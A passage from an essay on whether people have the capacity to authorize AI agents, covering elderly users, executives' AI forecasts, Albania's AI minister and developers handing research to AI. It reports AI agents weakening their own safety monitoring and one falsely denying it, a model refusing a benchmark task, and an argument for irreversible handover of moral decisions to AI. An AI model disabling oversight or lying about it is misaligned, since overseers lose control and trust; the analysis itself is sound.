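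The assessor can resolve this by asking about consequences as well as settings. To authorize unlimited access, the man must understand that he could miss his rent, be unable to pay for care, and have nothing to leave his children. Nourse and Shipsides and colleagues would count these facts, and there are more of them as the sums grow, even if the agent can be described briefly. He does not have to understand them better than other adults do, but because the loss could be severe, the assessor should check more carefully whether he does understand them, perhaps by returning on another day.

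### When refusing the agent is the riskier choice

People usually discuss high stakes as a reason to be careful about authorizing AI, but if the standard for decision-making capacity rises with the stakes, they can also be a reason to doubt the capacity of someone who refuses to authorize it.

Suppose a man of 80 has poor sight and mild memory loss, and his daughter offers him an agent that would reorder his heart tablets, pay his home insurance and tell her if he misses a delivery. He refuses because he has always done his own paperwork. Accepting by mistake would lose him a small fee and some privacy, but refusing by mistake could leave him without his tablets. An asymmetric sliding scale would therefore set a higher standard for refusing, so he might have the capacity to accept the agent but not to refuse it.

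This would be a troubling way to end up with an AI in one's house. In medicine, a recommended treatment usually has trials behind it, so a doctor can say with some confidence that refusing is dangerous. The daughter may know only that the agent has worked well for her. And if agents become more reliable, refusing one will become riskier by comparison, so he could lose the capacity to refuse because the product improved.

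Den Hartogh's version of the scale is fairer to him. His refusal may be a reason to ask whether he knows that he has missed two deliveries. If he knows this and still prefers to manage alone, he is entitled to take the risk. If he cannot understand this even with help, he could not have validly accepted the agent either, and whoever decides for him must consider his wish to do his own paperwork. The Act gives the same result, because it requires him to understand what would happen with the agent and without it.

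Agreement deserves the same attention. If he had said "Yes, dear" and pressed the button, his daughter probably wouldn't have asked him any questions. This is Wicclair's worry about low standards. The problem is likely to affect many more people than forced acceptance, because most agents are easy to accept.

### Caps, delays and the power to stop

If the standard depends on what a person could lose, a designer can lower it by reducing the potential loss. A cap of $200 a month raises the limit on p in the model from about 0.03 to 0.83. A bank could also hold each payment for a day, and the user could have a button that stops the agent immediately. Like the better news about choking, these measures change what is at stake without changing the person's mental abilities.

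These safeguards do not all protect the same people. A cap that the bank enforces works even if the user has forgotten it exists. A delay or a stop button protects only someone who notices trouble in time, and a man whose memory is failing may not. Counting the delay and the button in his favour would lower the standard he has to meet, even though those protections depend on the abilities in doubt. They should count if he has shown that he uses them, or if his daughter receives the alerts and can stop the agent herself.

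A cap also lets an assessor avoid an all-or-nothing answer. Someone who cannot understand what risking $30,000 would mean may easily understand losing $200, and can then authorize an agent with a $200 cap. This seems better than declaring them unable to use agents.

But the cap lowers the standard only while it stays in place. If the user can raise it to $30,000 with one tap, an assessor can infer very little about his capacity to make that change from his capacity to accept an agent with a $200 cap. Raising the cap is a new decision that puts much more of his money at risk, and he needs to understand those consequences when he makes it. The designer could help by adding a pause before the change and showing him the monthly total instead of the price of a dinner.

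## Executives and ministers who use AI to decide for other people

Executives and ministers who rely on AI risk other people's money, usually without those people having a say, whereas a man who lets an agent spend $30,000 a month mostly risks his own. Two examples from 2025, an experiment with executives and a government appointment in Albania, raise the question of whether a test designed for patients can be used to assess such decision-makers at all.

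### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

For *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Çelebi (2025) describes the procedure in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. Participants looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

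The two groups of executives started with similar price forecasts. Those who then consulted ChatGPT raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, while executives who had talked to peers became less likely to do so.

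Forecasts of one stock over one month are weak evidence about accuracy. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the more optimistic executives would have looked more accurate. The use of decimals in a forecast is also a doubtful measure of confidence, because an executive may have copied the figure from the chatbot. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data. Nobody reconsidered their forecast alone, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question twice.

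The optimism has some independent support. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models extend recent trends too far, although individual stocks tend to reverse, and that the models' ranges for future returns are too narrow. An executive who adopted such a forecast would take on both errors. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto and Rintel (2025) also found that, among 300 people planning events, those randomly given AI advice became more confident in the AI and in themselves.

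*Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper on AI and business strategy, reports mixed results from a larger experiment with managers. The 976 managers, recruited online, wrote a plan for a startup that would reduce restaurant food waste, then revised it alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a system of several AI agents. Managers who worked alone raised their estimate of the plan's chance of success by about 5 percentage points. The increase was 1.7 points larger with GPT-4o, a borderline result, and 3.3 points larger with Aristotle. Both systems also slightly raised managers' confidence in their plans. But two experts who rated the plans without knowing who had used AI saw an extra improvement only with GPT-4o, of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

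The added confidence was therefore partly justified for GPT-4o users but not, on average, for Aristotle users. The 113 participants with doctorates became much more optimistic with Aristotle, by 8.4 points, but did not write better plans. The 184 with at least ten years of managerial experience did write better plans with it. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that practical experience does more than education to help people use AI advice.

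Deferring to AI can also be the right choice. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to predict which of 30 crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The projects began after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have included the results. The best of the models beat the 346 managers who competed. Executives therefore need to know which questions AI answers better than they do, but many may not be considering this. Futurism reports a market-research survey of 200 British business leaders in which 62 percent said they used AI for most decisions and 70 percent said they had second-guessed their own ideas when AI disagreed.

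### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts to companies. He said Diella would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en trama de licitaciones* that Albania's national information society agency first built Diella as a chatbot, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

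The legal change was smaller than Diella's title suggests. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating Diella and for how it functions, so a human remained answerable. Albania's constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers, and opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. In agency terms, Rama is the principal, though he acts on behalf of citizens.

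The title also leaves open how much Diella decides. If it only drafts tender documents, officials still choose who gets the contract. If it ranks the bids and officials nearly always accept the ranking, it makes most of the choice, regardless of who has the legal authority to decide. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the government's decisions.

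By Diella's first anniversary, the agency that built it was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays a report by a network of investigative journalists, adds that the investigation covers alleged cooperation with a criminal group. An investigation does not establish guilt, and these allegations concern the agency, not choices Diella made. Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

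Rama still defends Diella. In September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026).

### Whether officials defer to algorithms

If officials accept whatever an algorithm recommends, it hardly matters that a human signs the decision. Researchers in the Netherlands ran three experiments in which participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about them. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants showed no more deference to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people in the first, 904 in the second, and 1,345 civil servants in the third.

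The second experiment did find a different bias. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made them more alert. If so, the result may not hold for officials elsewhere, or for Dutch officials once they have forgotten the scandal.

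In a newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. After answering, cadets usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

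On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the other group. These percentages include trials on which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and the other group had an 18.2 percent chance, according to a statistical model. Cadets also took the AI's reliability into account, switching 8.5 percent of the time when the instructions described it as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The other group hardly distinguished between the two.

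Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include trials on which the cadet had already given the same answer as the AI and had no reason to switch. Each cadet did five easier trials, and about four in nine trials came with AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

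The cadets' training may explain why they resisted wrong advice, but the experiment cannot show this. They were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with 52 percent, though the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Having a stake in the work may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers on tasks that meant nothing to them. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four others found none.

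### Do they appreciate what they are doing?

The executives took advice from ChatGPT but did not authorize it to act. To appreciate their situation, they had to see that the price on their own screen could be wrong. Most could surely have said that chatbots make mistakes. One suggested explanation for the result is that many were impressed by ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers and gave them more weight than their own judgment. If so, they knew the general fact but failed to apply it, much like the student who told an agent to send an email and then wished it had asked first.

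Like the testers' approval of a dangerous command, this is not a sign of incapacity, because no impairment caused it. The discussion groups also suggest this, since the executives randomly assigned to talk to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The ChatGPT users would probably have done the same if somebody had questioned their forecasts.

Rama is harder to judge from a distance. He most needed to appreciate that although software cannot want a bribe, the people who build it and write its instructions can, including people in his own government. His promise of tenders without corruption is poor evidence that he missed this, because politicians do not always believe what they promise voters. Even if he did miss it, enthusiasm for technology often leads healthy people to mistaken beliefs. In *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella* ("The prime minister is coming to understand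 what Diella is"), the columnist Thoma Gëllçi welcomes Rama's growing understanding as good news at last. Even this unflattering view implies that Rama was able to learn what Diella is, though slowly.

On this evidence, then, neither the executives nor Rama lacked capacity. Shareholders and taxpayers may find that little comfort.

### Why deciding for others may require more

Capacity law lets people make unwise decisions because they are deciding about their own lives, but it already holds people who decide for others to a different standard. A woman may refuse an operation for a foolish reason, but if she is deciding whether her father, who lacks capacity, should have one, she must act in his best interests. Her own capacity does not entitle her to decide foolishly for him, and an executive who manages other people's pensions is in much the same position.

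Inclusivity matters less here too. An inclusive standard keeps ordinary adults from losing control over part of their own lives, but someone who fails a test of fitness for office loses, at most, a job. A standard for ministers who hand procurement to an AI could be one that most people would fail, just as most would fail a pilot's exam. Ministers could also be required to prove that they meet it, as pilots have to prove their skill, even though patients do not have to prove their capacity.

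Reasoning also needs a different standard when someone decides for other people. By the medical standard, a patient may decide against an operation because she hates hospitals. A minister who chose a bridge builder because he loves new technology could meet that standard and still be doing his job badly.

The difference is clearest when nobody knows how often a system fails. Ruth could validly accept an email agent with an unknown error rate because she mostly risked her own money and friendships. A minister has no comparable right to let an AI choose between bidders once he learns that nobody has measured how often it picks the wrong one. He should have somebody measure that first or leave the decision to people.

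A minister who relies on AI does not need to measure its performance himself, but he does need someone competent and independent to tell him how it fails. Ministers approve bridges without being engineers because they can ask engineers who did not design the bridge. If Albania's information society agency both built Diella and advised the government on how well it worked, Rama lacked such an adviser, regardless of his own intelligence.

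Accountability can make up for some lack of expertise, since people who have to answer for mistakes have a reason to check. Parliament can question Rama and voters can remove him, but neither can do anything comparable to Diella. But accountability may also push people to defer to AI. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who wants opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences. A doctor might therefore follow advice she believes is wrong. Her appreciation is intact, so a capacity assessment would find no problem, but her patient would go without painkillers. Officials need to answer for following bad advice, not only for overruling good advice.

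### Capacity as a minimum

Someone could accept all this and still argue that capacity should be a minimum requirement for office. Suppose a finance minister with a doctorate in computer science goes without sleep for a week, comes to believe, like Ms. A, that a dead relative is speaking to him through a chatbot, and lets it set the budget. He would pass any exam about AI, and parliament could still hold him to account in the spring. Only an assessment of appreciation would identify what is wrong with him, and citizens need someone to carry it out before he signs the budget.

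Accountability also seems to depend on capacity. It is unfair to blame someone for authorizing something they were unable to understand, though the people who left them in office might deserve blame.

A low minimum also protects voters' choice of politicians. Voters may reasonably prefer a minister who knows little about technology but shares their priorities, and an expertise test would let examiners overrule them. The argument is weaker for executives and appointed officials, whom nobody elected. It also allows rules about particular decisions. A country could let anyone voters choose run a ministry, but forbid the minister to let an AI decide tenders until an independent body has tested the system.

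The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects even a minimum standard for elected office, holding that a person's decision-making ability cannot justify excluding disabled people from standing for election. Its concern is valid, because opponents could demand an assessment of a minister with a known illness while ignoring equally confused colleagues. The government could reduce this danger by asking everyone who wants to authorize an AI system the same questions, as a condition of using the system rather than of holding office. A minister who could not answer them would keep his seat and his vote, but someone else would decide whether to authorize the AI.

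The minimum standard for decision-making capacity is so low that it would exclude hardly anyone. Nearly all the people who made their forecasts worse by using ChatGPT would meet it, as would civil servants who followed a biased prediction. The requirement is still worth keeping for the rare minister who lacks capacity because of illness, but most protection for the public has to come from expertise and accountability.

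### How skills and values can wear away

Using AI may make a person who is fit for office less fit. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI advice can weaken the competence and authenticity that a skilled decision-maker needs. Competence is the ability to make informed judgments in her field, and authenticity requires that her decisions rest on her own values.

Competence can suffer immediately because AI gives few signs that it is failing. A radiologist can see when a patient breathes during a scan and knows the image will be unreliable. An official reading an AI's ranking of bids usually has no such signal, since a bad ranking may look just like a good one. Even if she knows the AI is sometimes wrong, she cannot tell when to rely on it and when to stop and think.

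Over time, she may also lose the skill to check it. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which financial professionals said they knew less about their customers as they relied more on decision-support systems, and auditors who had mainly worked with such systems did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. This loss of confidence can occur together with the executives' overconfidence. An executive may feel sure of a forecast she made with ChatGPT and unsure of any she would make without it.

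Changes in values are harder to notice. In one experiment, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a language model that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 percent noticed it when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues think that many small shifts of this kind could leave people with values they never chose and would reject if they saw what had happened.

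A change in values through AI use matters more for officials than for most users, because voters choose politicians partly for their values. Suppose a minister wins office by promising to favour small local firms, then spends two years reading AI assessments that reward size and low prices. She may come to think her old view was naive. All four decision-making abilities are intact, and she would give good reasons for her new priorities. The assessments may have changed her values, or she may have learned something true about small firms, and neither she nor a capacity assessor could easily tell which.

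Evidence for lasting change is still limited. Much of the research on lost skills concerns older kinds of software, and the experiments on opinions and bias mostly tested people shortly after they used the AI. A University of Stavanger trial for people with leadership responsibility, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), ended in November 2026. It should show how earlier AI advice affects later judgments, at least over three short cases.

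Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people work of their own instead of having them correct an AI's. In a study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. Together they found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. A procurement official could likewise rank the bids before seeing the AI's ranking, then explain any change of mind to a colleague who had seen neither ranking. This would also give the official the kind of discussion that improved the executives' forecasts.

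## AI developers who hand research to systems that outperform them

Engineers at AI companies know more about AI systems than anyone else, and a minister who knows little about AI can ask them how a system fails. These engineers should therefore be the principals most likely to understand what they authorize, but they have begun to hand research to systems that do parts of it better than they can.

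### Claude Opus 5.5 compared with human experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight new tasks of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing training data. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a second model wrote and ran the code. The second model was the same in every run, so that the tested models' programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

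Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

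The interval is wide because results varied greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, so its figure comes from seven. Final scores, which ignore how much computing a model used, doubled about every 15 months, much more slowly than efficiency did. Because Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems, the results do not show whether a model would have chosen problems worth solving.

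In the same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The principals were among the best-informed in the world, yet their agents still assumed permission that nobody had intended to give.

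### The argument that nobody can appreciate the handover

Suppose a developer wants to let such a system run her company's research. She has no impairment, and she could pass any exam about AI. One can still argue that she lacks capacity:

1. A person can validly authorize something only if she appreciates what she is authorizing.
2. A developer who hands over research authorizes the choices the system will make.
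3. If the system outperforms her, she cannot know beforehand what those choices will be or what they will be worth.
4. She therefore does not appreciate what she is authorizing.
5. Everyone else is in the same position or a worse one, so nobody has the capacity to hand research to such a system.

English law would reject the conclusion immediately, because the developer has no impairment. But if the argument's other steps were sound, her approval would still deserve no more weight than a careless click.

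### Options that people could not understand

The claim that the developer cannot know the system's choices beforehand is true of all research if it means only that results are uncertain. People run experiments because they cannot predict the results, and AI models cannot predict them very well either. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, the forecasts improved on a naive guess by only about half as much as random variation allows. People do not conclude that a laboratory director lacks capacity because she approves experiments with unknown results.

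Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people in every respect, to have options that nobody could have dreamed of and that human concepts fit badly. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines people who serve ants. In one story, the people find it satisfying to kill anteaters, so they breed more on farms, release them beside the colonies, and kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and could not understand what an anteater farm is even if somebody tried to tell them.

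If developers were in the ants' position, they would lack appreciation even on the thin reading, because nobody can believe that a fact applies to her if she cannot understand it. Ruth, by contrast, could learn about false bills in a minute and then believe that one might reach her own agent.

Developers in 2026 can still follow and criticize the work of AI systems that outperform experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the submissions in their study by novelty, and it found that every component was already in the published literature. Most of the experts' submissions also combined known methods. People reading the transcripts could also see what the models did badly. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether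 a result was due to chance.

Conitzer accepts that his argument may not cover AI that is merely faster than people or better at particular things. He also considers AI that is not superintelligent but can build a superintelligent successor, the case closest to a research handover. He thinks such an AI would probably know as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence. A developer might understand the system she authorizes quite well and still have no idea what it will build, and the system might not know either.

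### Choices whose value nobody can know beforehand

Even a developer who could list the system's likely choices might not know how much she would value the results. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) illustrates this kind of problem in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* with the example of someone whom Dracula invites to become a vampire. She cannot know what being a vampire is like until she is one, and becoming one will permanently change what she cares about, so she has no good way to compare the two lives beforehand. Paul thinks real decisions, such as whether to have a child, can have the same structure.

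Paul's problem arises when a choice depends on what a new life will feel like. A developer mostly wants to know whether the research will be correct and whether it will hurt anyone, and she can learn a lot about both without imagining a new kind of experience. Paul's problem therefore mainly affects the richer reading of appreciation, which requires a person to imagine living with the result.

Two of her points do carry over. First, the choice may change the standards by which the person later judges it. A team that has followed a system's research advice for three years may come to find its own earlier interests naive, and would then probably approve of the handover whether or not it had gone well. Second, testimony from those who have already made the choice is hard to use. The vampires all recommend becoming a vampire, but they have a reputation for manipulation, and the change may have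 twisted their desires. Developers have a similar reason for caution if they ask the system whether to give it more authority, or ask colleagues who have relied on it for years.

Other philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of someone who has never tasted a yellow grape but can reasonably guess its taste from green and red ones. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that such resemblances give partial knowledge, which is often enough to estimate rationally how desirable an experience would be. These replies work well for a system that does familiar research faster, but weaken as the new thing resembles less of what a person knows. The encyclopedia mentions gaining a new sense as a hard case, and Conitzer's superintelligence would surely be another.

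In *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, Villiger (2024) argues that patients with severe depression can give informed consent to treatment with psychedelic drugs, even though they cannot imagine the experience and it may change their values. He reasons that they know their present condition is terrible and can look at how the treatment has worked for others. He cites an analysis in which 57 percent of patients responded, and reviews that found no serious lasting harm attributable to the drugs. Jacobs disagrees in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, calling the decision a leap of faith, partly because patients cannot know who they will be afterwards.

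Of these replies, Villiger's suits developers best because they, too, can study a record. But it applies only when the person choosing has a bad starting point, and he doubts that people who take psychedelics to stop smoking usually do. Many of these smokers later ranked quitting among the least important results of taking the drugs, which suggests that they had not understood what they were choosing. A company whose researchers are merely slower than an AI system seems more like the smokers than the depressed patients. Someone with an illness that faster research might cure would judge the company's starting point differently.

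The record also has to come from similar cases. Villiger warns that the results for psychedelics come from small, closely supervised trials, and he wants supervision to loosen gradually and to stop loosening if the results get worse. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whose work the encyclopedia describes, argues that someone who hears that half of all patients benefit does not know her own chances unless she can rule out being in a group with different odds. A year of open-ended research may well belong to a different group from 40 hours on a task with a clear score. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, but they think this was partly because they had carefully designed the tasks to prevent it.

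### What the developer actually authorizes

The argument also assumes that a developer authorizes each of the system's later choices and so has to appreciate each one. People who appoint a health care proxy do not authorize every later treatment, which is partly why they face a lower standard. Likewise, a developer may only need to appreciate the handover itself. She would have to appreciate what the system is allowed to decide without asking, how she can stop it, how well it has done similar work, and what this means for her company and for other people. She would also have to accept that the system may do things that nobody at the company understands, a possibility that is easy to explain.

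This reply works only if there is a limit on the damage, like the cap on Ruth's bills, that holds even if the system misreads its instructions. Monitoring is supposed to help provide that limit. The reply requires developers to get only a few things right, but one of them is the scope of what they have handed over, and the two OpenAI cases suggest that developers can be wrong about it.

A narrow scope also has drawbacks. In another of Conitzer's stories, people are allowed to take only actions that the ants can recognize. The people lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. A company that allowed only experiments its staff could follow would know what it was authorizing, but it might miss the discoveries it wanted the system to make.

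Handovers also tend to happen in stages. A company might let a system write code, then choose experiments, then propose topics, without deciding to give it control of research. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person opts when she faces a large and irrevocable choice as her own, and drifts when she becomes committed through small steps without noticing. Ji thinks AI can make drifting look like opting by presenting a path as the obvious or efficient one. Ji proposes protecting "meta-capacity", the ability to form, question and revise one's aims. Other people and institutions help to sustain this ability.

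Ji's paper is conceptual and concerns careers and other life choices, so it does not show that AI developers drift. But it identifies a weakness in the advice to proceed gradually. Small steps let a company reconsider after each one, provided somebody considers their combined effect. English judges add up the gifts a donor makes over a short period, and an assessor could likewise add up the permissions a developer grants by asking what the system can now do that it could not do a year ago.

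### A test that everyone would fail

Inclusivity counts against the conclusion that nobody has capacity. A supporter of the argument could reply that inclusivity allows exceptions. Handing research to a superior system is not an everyday decision, and perhaps no human has the capacity to make it.

The main purpose of finding that someone lacks capacity is to pass the decision to someone better able to make it. If no human has the capacity to decide whether to hand research to an AI system, only the system is left to decide, and hardly anyone who fears the handover would want that. Leaving research with people is also a choice, and under the English Act a person must understand its foreseeable consequences too. Nobody can say which cures would be delayed or what rival companies would do in the meantime. People understand this choice better because they have long experience of doing research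 themselves, but a standard that demanded full knowledge would also invalidate a refusal to hand research over.

Someone who thinks no company should hand its research to AI systems that outperform it can argue for a law against doing so, on the grounds that it endangers other people. The law would apply even to a developer who fully appreciated what they were doing, much as a speed limit applies to good drivers.

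### Valid consent without full knowledge

Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, points out that people who agree to use some AI products cannot know what they are agreeing to, because the products can change how they work afterwards. Steinberg calls this radical ignorance. Yet people seem to give valid consent in other situations where they are just as ignorant. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy in the right way. Medicine gives this some support, since patients depend heavily on what other people know when they exercise their autonomy (Wilkinson and Levy, 2024, *Scaffolding informed consent*).

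For AI developers, suitable institutions might include outside testers with full access to the system, a duty to publish incidents, and someone outside the research team with the power to halt its work. A company might, however, set up weak versions of these and then declare its authorization valid. Levinson and Pozen (2026), in *Disconsents*, describe American law as relying increasingly on consent while meaningful consent becomes harder to obtain. They list "defining consent down" among the possible responses, and argue that reforming the rules of consent will typically fail to protect vulnerable people. Most of the people a research handover might harm do not work at the company, and no committee there can consent for them.

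In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, Taylor (2024) argues that ignorance and false beliefs can undermine a person's consent but never her autonomy. Arguments about AI developers tend to conflate the two. Taylor writes about medical treatment, but if he is right, a developer who hands over research without knowing what will happen has still made an autonomous decision, even if it falls short of informed consent. She could not later disown the decision by saying that nobody knew what would happen, because she was aware of that when she made it.

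### Results that a program can check

Sometimes a principal does not need to understand what a system has done, because something else can check it. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. If an AI system writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step, a research director can rely on the result even if she cannot follow the proof. She still needs good reason to trust the checker, and an expert to confirm that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The expert's task is manageable because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

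Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can check in the same way whether the theorem was worth proving or whether a research direction was well chosen. The tasks in TasteVal fall between these cases because each had a score that the models could consult. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, but one would expect it if the models had relied on the score for guidance.

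Anthropic has tried to measure judgment about research proposals with a benchmark called TASTE, which is separate from TasteVal. It contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with 77 percent of the labels. Models did worse than the researchers, but a reader of the post *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their scores, while the models had no opportunity to do so. The reply confirmed this and added that the researchers had agreed better than chance only after the discussion.

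A benchmark like this can test whether a model shares the experts' judgment, but not whether its judgment is better, because any disagreement with the experts counts as a mistake. A developer who wants to let the system choose research directions because it chooses better than she does would have to confirm that another way, probably by waiting years for results. Even then, she would not learn what the directions she rejected would have produced.

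She could shorten the wait by asking for predictions. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 spend more time thinking between experiments, it often wrote numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. A company could require the system to do the same for research directions, by predicting what it will find in six weeks and stating what result would show that the direction was a mistake. The staff would then have a record they could check without matching the system's judgment. Until such a record exists, a developer has much better grounds for handing over proofs than the research agenda.

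### Handing over moral questions

Answers to moral questions are even harder to check, but some people want AI to decide them too. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, the writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The post predicts that AI could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. It favours systems that revise their values in response to moral arguments, because people left in control would probably make terrible moral mistakes or lock in today's values.

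Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and they should be good at philosophy, willing to change their values, stable in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, and already successful at less important decisions, such as running a company. A person could appreciate whether the systems meet these conditions without following every later decision, so the post fits well with the view that the person has to appreciate the handover itself.

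Some of the conditions would be hard to verify. The post suggests testing skill at philosophy by surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks, but as with research proposals, the judges would be people whom the AI is supposed to surpass. The post also compares the handover to electing representatives. Voters can remove their representatives, but none of the six conditions requires that people be able to take the decisions back.

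Reversing the handover would also defeat part of its purpose. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people who stayed in control would often refuse to act on correct moral conclusions they disliked. Anyone who authorized the handover would therefore have to appreciate that the AI might do things she would forbid if it asked her. This is simple to state, and many people would probably decline once they appreciated it.

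### Taking research back after people depend on the system

One of the best reasons to require less understanding from people who authorize AI agents is that they can easily withdraw their authorization. A developer may be able to stop a research system in seconds, but how useful this is to her depends on whether her company can carry on without the system.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI seizing power. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces people in one role after another, that need shrinks, and anyone who holds back falls behind competitors. People might keep the formal right to reverse each step long after reversal had become impractical. This prediction about whole societies is unproven, but a single company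 could get into the same position sooner.

TasteVal's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that work taking ten hours of computing with Opus 5.5 would take the best experts about 23 hours, which a company could tolerate. If efficiency kept doubling every three months for another year, the experts would need about 37 times as much computing time as the AI, so work that took the AI ten hours would take them more than two weeks. The trend may not last, and it may not hold outside these tasks. However, the comparison assumes experts who are still in practice, and people who have left experiments to AI for several years may be slower. Some programmers in METR's second experiment were already holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

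An assessor could ask the developer what her team would do if it switched the system off. If she says they would return to their old methods and work at half the speed, and they have tried this recently, she can count on being able to withdraw. If nobody on the team remembers how to run the experiments, she is more like the donors in *Re K, Re F*, who had to understand that they might be unable to revoke the power on their own. Before the handover, while she could still practically refuse, she would need to understand that she might be unable to withdraw later.

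A company could find out how dependent it is on the system by running a few projects each year without it and recording how much longer they take. The staff might resent this, and the projects would cost money that a competitor could spend on something else. But if the team can no longer finish a project without the system, the company should assume that any further authority it gives the system will be permanent.

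## When the company that sells the agent judges its users

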